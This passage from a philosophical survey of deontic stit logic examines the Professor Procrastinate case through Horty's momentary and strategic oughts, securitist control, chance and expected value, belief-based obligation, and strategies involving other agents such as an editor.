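Later work in stit logic may offer a way to state that fact. In *Where Responsibility Takes You*, Canavotto (2020) combined stit logic with a logic of counterfactuals to study causal responsibility, which often depends on what would have happened if people had acted differently. Thomason and Anil Gupta had studied counterfactuals in branching time in 1981, but their theory did not represent agents, so it could not fully capture claims about what some people would have done if others had behaved differently. Canavotto defined a notion of similarity to develop three ways of evaluating such counterfactuals in stit logic, and also considered how to treat deviant choices.

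This project is about responsibility, not actualism, so its application to Procrastinate is an inference. Suppose we label neglecting the review as his normal choice at m₂ and writing it as a deviant one, and suppose the history closest to h₃ on which he accepts is h₂, the one with no deviant choice. Then it is true on h₃ that if he had accepted, he would not have written. He is still able to write, because the label does not remove h₁ from the tree. An actualist could then hold both that the future is open and that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would do.

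This would not make Horty's theory actualist. The strategic ought would still compare all three strategies and require the agent to accept, so an actualist would also need a new ought that compares only the selected histories. That ought would violate inheritance for the same reason that Goble's does. The counterfactual would not persuade a possibilist either, because possibilists already agree that the agent would not write.

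The new ought would also have a problem on h₁, where Procrastinate accepts and writes. If h₁ counts as the closest history to itself, he ought to accept on h₁ but ought to decline on h₂ and h₃. His obligation would again depend on what he actually does, which is what Nair found odd in Goble's logic. If the label instead determines the answer on every history, he ought to decline whatever he does. But then it would be true on h₁ that he would not write if he accepted, even though he accepts and writes there.

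## Which future choices count, and what chance and other agents change

Actualists always count Procrastinate's future neglect against accepting the review, possibilists never do, and securitists do only if he cannot prevent it by what he intends now. The possibilist's verdict also depends on the choice of field, and the securitist view suggests how to make that choice.

### The choices an agent controls now

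Nair traces the idea to Holly Smith and says that Jacob Ross and Douglas Portmore developed it. He starts from an undisputed case in which a man could make everyone slightly happier by pushing a button in front of him, but is cruel and has decided not to. The fact that he won't push it doesn't excuse him, because pushing it is up to him. In Nair's simplified definition, an act is under someone's present intentional control if and only if they would do it if they now intended to, and would refrain if they now intended to refrain.

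Portmore proposes a corresponding principle in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*. When we ask whether someone ought to do one act, we should not hold fixed whether they will do another if they have the same control over both. In his example, Dr. Singh has two drugs that together would cure her patient of a painful condition. Either drug alone would kill him, and if he gets neither, his condition will become incurable. She is his jilted lover and is about to kill him by injecting only the first drug. An actualist reasons that since she won't inject the second drug, she ought not to inject the first. Portmore thinks this is a fallacy, because whether she injects each drug depends on the same intention.

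Horty's momentary ought gives the same answer as Portmore's view here. Injecting both drugs is one of the four actions open to Dr. Singh at that moment, and it dominates the other three. She therefore ought to inject both and, by inheritance, ought to inject the first. If control is what matters, delaying the second act by weeks does not seem to justify a different verdict.

Portmore's Professor Malice is in that position. He is the best person to review a book but dislikes its author, and if he accepted he would write an unfair review, which is the worst outcome. But he always does what he intends. If he now intended to accept and write a fair review, he would do so, and therefore he ought to accept. Portmore suspects that Jackson and Pargetter imagined Procrastinate differently, as someone who would fail to write even if he formed the intention when the invitation arrived. If Procrastinate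 is like that, securitists agree with actualists that he ought to decline.

But they reject Jackson and Pargetter's other claim, that he ought to accept and write. Nothing Procrastinate could intend today would get the review written, so accepting and writing is not yet an option for him, and he has no obligation to do it. Inheritance therefore still holds. If he accepts anyway, writing will be under his control when the time comes, and he ought to write then despite his weakness. Portmore similarly holds that someone who will drink too much tonight, whatever he intends now, ought to arrange a ride home.

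Nair proposes that when we ask what someone ought to do now, the right field is the set of choices now under their intentional control. For Malice, the field includes both the answer and the review, so the only optimal strategy is to accept and write fairly, and he ought to accept. For Procrastinate, the field includes only the present moment, and the strategic ought reduces to the momentary one. On this proposal, we no longer have to choose between Horty's two oughts.

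The proposal does not fully reproduce securitism. When Procrastinate lacks control over the review, securitists say that he ought to decline, while Horty's theory only permits him to. Securitists assume that accepting would have a single outcome, neglect, with a value of 0. Horty's theory still counts both h₁ and h₂ as possible outcomes of accepting, because Procrastinate will be able to write at m₂ even though that choice lies outside the field. Nair adds that the smaller field brings back the result he found odd, that Procrastinate has no obligation to avoid accepting and then neglecting the review.

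Horty's conditional ought could close this gap. It already implies that Procrastinate ought to decline given that he does not write, but actualists lacked a good reason to drop the condition. Securitists have a reason, because they hold that we may take his neglect as given when it is outside his present control. This would require Procrastinate to decline without requiring the same of Malice. But the two professors have the same tree, so we would have to add a fact that Horty's trees leave out, namely what each professor can now control.

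Stit logic does include a different kind of control. In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2026) formalized ten readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can". Horty's momentary ought satisfies the reading on which some available action must guarantee what the agent ought to bring about. A stronger reading requires control, which means that the agent also has an action that guarantees the opposite. At m₁, Procrastinate can guarantee that he will not write but cannot guarantee that he will, so he lacks this kind of control over the review. If strategies replace actions in the definition, he has it, but so does Malice. Securitists distinguish the two men by what would happen if they formed an intention, but the framework does not represent intentions, as McNamara remarked in *Agency and Deontic Logic, by John F. Horty*.

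Nair's proposal may also fail to pick out a field. Suppose a man's present intentions can ensure that he goes to work tomorrow but not that he refuses a third drink tonight. He then controls the later choice but not the earlier one. A field cannot skip moments, so the choices he controls do not form a field.

A possibilist will object that securitism still lets people off because of their own vices. It excuses Procrastinate but not Malice, so it concedes less than actualism does, but the concession can be just as hard to accept when the stakes are high. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, and no intention he could form today would stop him tomorrow. If we rank his options by their outcomes alone, securitism implies that he ought to kill one person today. Portmore points out that actualists need not rank options this way, because a Kantian can hold that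 an agent ought to prefer any future in which he does not now violate the moral law. Securitists can say the same. The objection is then to ranking options by outcomes alone, but securitists who do so have no obvious answer.

### Chance

Even someone with perfect control over his own conduct can't always guarantee a good result. Suppose Procrastinate's review would normally be worth 10, but a printing error could make it worth only 1. The strategy of accepting and writing the review then allows two histories, worth 10 and 1, while declining is still worth 5. Neither strategy dominates the other, but both dominate accepting and neglecting the review, which is worth 0. Procrastinate therefore ought to avoid accepting and then neglecting the review, but he has no obligation to accept.

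Any chance of the printing error, even one in a million, removes the obligation. The strategic ought is therefore open to the objection that McNamara raised against the momentary ought with his example of the driver who might be killed on the way to an appointment. He noted that the driver has no numerical probabilities to go on either, so people in her position are apparently not relying on expected value. They must be relying on something stronger than dominance, or on something else entirely. Until we know what it is, he argued, we cannot tell whether it builds on Horty's theory or bypasses it.

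We can recover some obligations by treating chance events as circumstances, as Horty treats other people's simultaneous choices. Suppose chance determines, at the moment Procrastinate answers, whether the journal will survive. His review is worth 10 if the journal survives and 1 if it doesn't, and a substitute's review is worth 5 if it survives and 0 if it doesn't. As with Ann's wheat and barley, the sets {10, 1} and {5, 0} are incomparable, but accepting and writing is better in each circumstance and so becomes dominant. This would extend Horty's definition for strategies, which compares only the sets. It does not recover an obligation for the driver, because if someone runs the light, she would have done better to stay at home.

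Expected value is a more general remedy. If p is the probability that the review is printed correctly, the expected value of accepting and writing is

10p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 9p.

Accepting and writing is worth more than 5 when p is greater than 4/9. If printing errors affect one review in a hundred, it is worth 9.91, so Procrastinate ought to accept.

Unlike dominance, the calculation depends on more than the order of the values. If declining were worth 9.5 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but he ought to accept only if p exceeded 17/18. Nair says that anyone who uses expected values must explain how to measure the value of an outcome and why it makes sense to multiply these values by probabilities and add them up.

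Horty's doubts about probabilities were strongest for free choices, and the calculation above assigns no probability to Procrastinate's decision to write the review. Its only probability, p, is that of a correct printing once the review exists, so Horty's doubts have little force against it.

Suppose we assign that decision a probability, q. The expected value of accepting is then q(1 + 9p), and if q is as low as in Chappell's version of the case, he ought to decline. Expected value therefore favours neither side of the original dispute. Possibilists can use it to compare complete strategies, assigning probabilities only to chance events, and actualists can use it to compare the answers he could give today, assigning probabilities to his later choices as well.

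A more cautious rule would assign probabilities only to chance events and rank one action above another only if its expected value is higher whatever the agent later chooses. With p at 0.99, the expected value of accepting could be anything from 0 to 9.91, depending on Procrastinate's later choice. Declining is worth 5, so this rule again requires neither accepting nor declining at m₁. Like dominance, it gives the possibilist's verdict only with strategies.

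Securitists need probabilities too. Portmore observes that if a man at a craps table passes up his turn to throw the dice, there may be no fact about what he would have rolled. Portmore therefore evaluates acts by their prospects, meaning the probabilities of their possible outcomes. This suggests that a securitist could handle partial control by using the probability that Procrastinate would write if he now intended to, instead of the probability that he will write if he accepts. With p at 0.99, he ought to accept if the probability that he would write if he now intended to is a little over one half.

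Probabilities can also stand for an agent's beliefs, as in Ramírez Abarca and Broersen's *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021). For them, an agent has a belief-based obligation to see to something if every action that maximizes expected value, given the agent's beliefs, ensures it. They distinguish this from what the agent objectively ought to do, which they define by dominance, as Horty did, and from what the agent ought to do given what he or she knows.

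Ramírez Abarca and Broersen take their example from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly if the patient has eaten in the past eight hours. Because of a mistake in the patient's chart, the anaesthetist doesn't know that he ate a full meal an hour before he was admitted. She gives the anaesthetic and causes his death, but they hold that she is not culpable, and that she is justified in thinking she did what she ought to have done. They also allow agents to revise their beliefs after learning something they had given a probability of zero, which ordinary conditional probability does not permit.

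This partly answers Horty, because a degree of belief about a free choice is meaningful even if the choice has no objective probability. The rule is harder to accept in Procrastinate's case, because it compares actions at a single moment and an agent can have beliefs about his own later choices. Procrastinate's belief-based obligation is to decline if he is certain that he will neglect the review, but to accept if he deceives himself and is certain that he will write it. We may want to excuse him for acting on a false belief, as we excuse the anaesthetist, but his mistake comes from ignoring his own record, while hers came from someone else's error.

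### Other agents

Horty defined the strategic ought only for an agent acting alone. His method of comparing options state by state works when agents choose at the same time. But over a series of choices, other people act at different moments and may respond to what the agent has done, so it is unclear which facts about them are independent of the agent's strategy.

Suppose an editor decides whether to publish a review after she receives it. Procrastinate's review is worth 10 if she publishes it and 1 if she shelves it. A substitute's review is worth 5 or 0. In the tree, she makes this decision at one moment if Procrastinate writes and at a different moment if he declines. She has four strategies:

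| The editor's strategy | Procrastinate accepts and writes | Procrastinate declines |
|---|---|---|
| Publish either review | 10 | 5 |
| Shelve either review | 1 | 0 |
| Publish only Procrastinate's | 10 | 0 |
| Publish only the substitute's | 1 | 5 |

Accepting and writing dominates declining if only the first two count as circumstances, but if all four count it does not, because it is worse in the last row. If the editor had to decide at the same moment as Procrastinate, she would have only two actions, publishing and shelving, and the problem would not come up.

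Game theorists would count all four rows, since the editor's strategy can be fixed even when it tells her to act differently in different situations. But Horty wanted circumstances that are causally independent of the agent's choice, and in the last two rows Procrastinate's answer affects whether the editor publishes. Still, it seems wrong to leave those rows out, because a real editor might well prefer the substitute.

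A group's action at a moment is the set of histories that its members' actions have in common, and a group strategy assigns one such action to each of several moments. We can then treat Procrastinate and the editor as a single agent acting alone and apply Horty's definition unchanged. Their best joint strategy is worth 10, so together they ought to see to it that he accepts and writes and she publishes. It does not follow that Procrastinate ought to accept, because he would do better to decline if the editor is going to publish only the substitute's review.

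If two groups have no members in common, any complete and irredundant strategy for one is compatible with any such strategy for the other in the same field, meaning that some history belongs to both. Each of the editor's strategies can therefore be combined with each of Procrastinate's. Independence also requires that Procrastinate would not change the editor's strategy by changing his own, and the tree does not show whether he would.

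Another approach avoids the problem by applying the momentary ought again at each new moment. Van Berkel's doctoral thesis, *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (2023), gave the first complete set of axioms for a logic that combines Horty's obligations with statements about past and future. In its main example, John and Paul ought to try to work out their differences. If both try, each ought later to thank the other, and if either fails to try, both ought to get help from their friends.

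Van Berkel used this example to show that such a logic needs more than two values for histories. Suppose every history is worth either 1 or 0. For John and Paul each to have an obligation he could violate, either every history on which both comply must be worth 1, or every history on which both violate their obligations must be worth 0. In the first case, they have no further obligations they could violate after both comply, and in the second they have none after both fail to comply. The example includes further obligations in both situations, so it cannot be represented with two values, but it can be with the values 4, 3, 2 and 1.

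In this logic we can say that if Procrastinate accepts, he will later have an obligation to write. But its obligations are still momentary, so at m₁ he has no obligation to accept and write.
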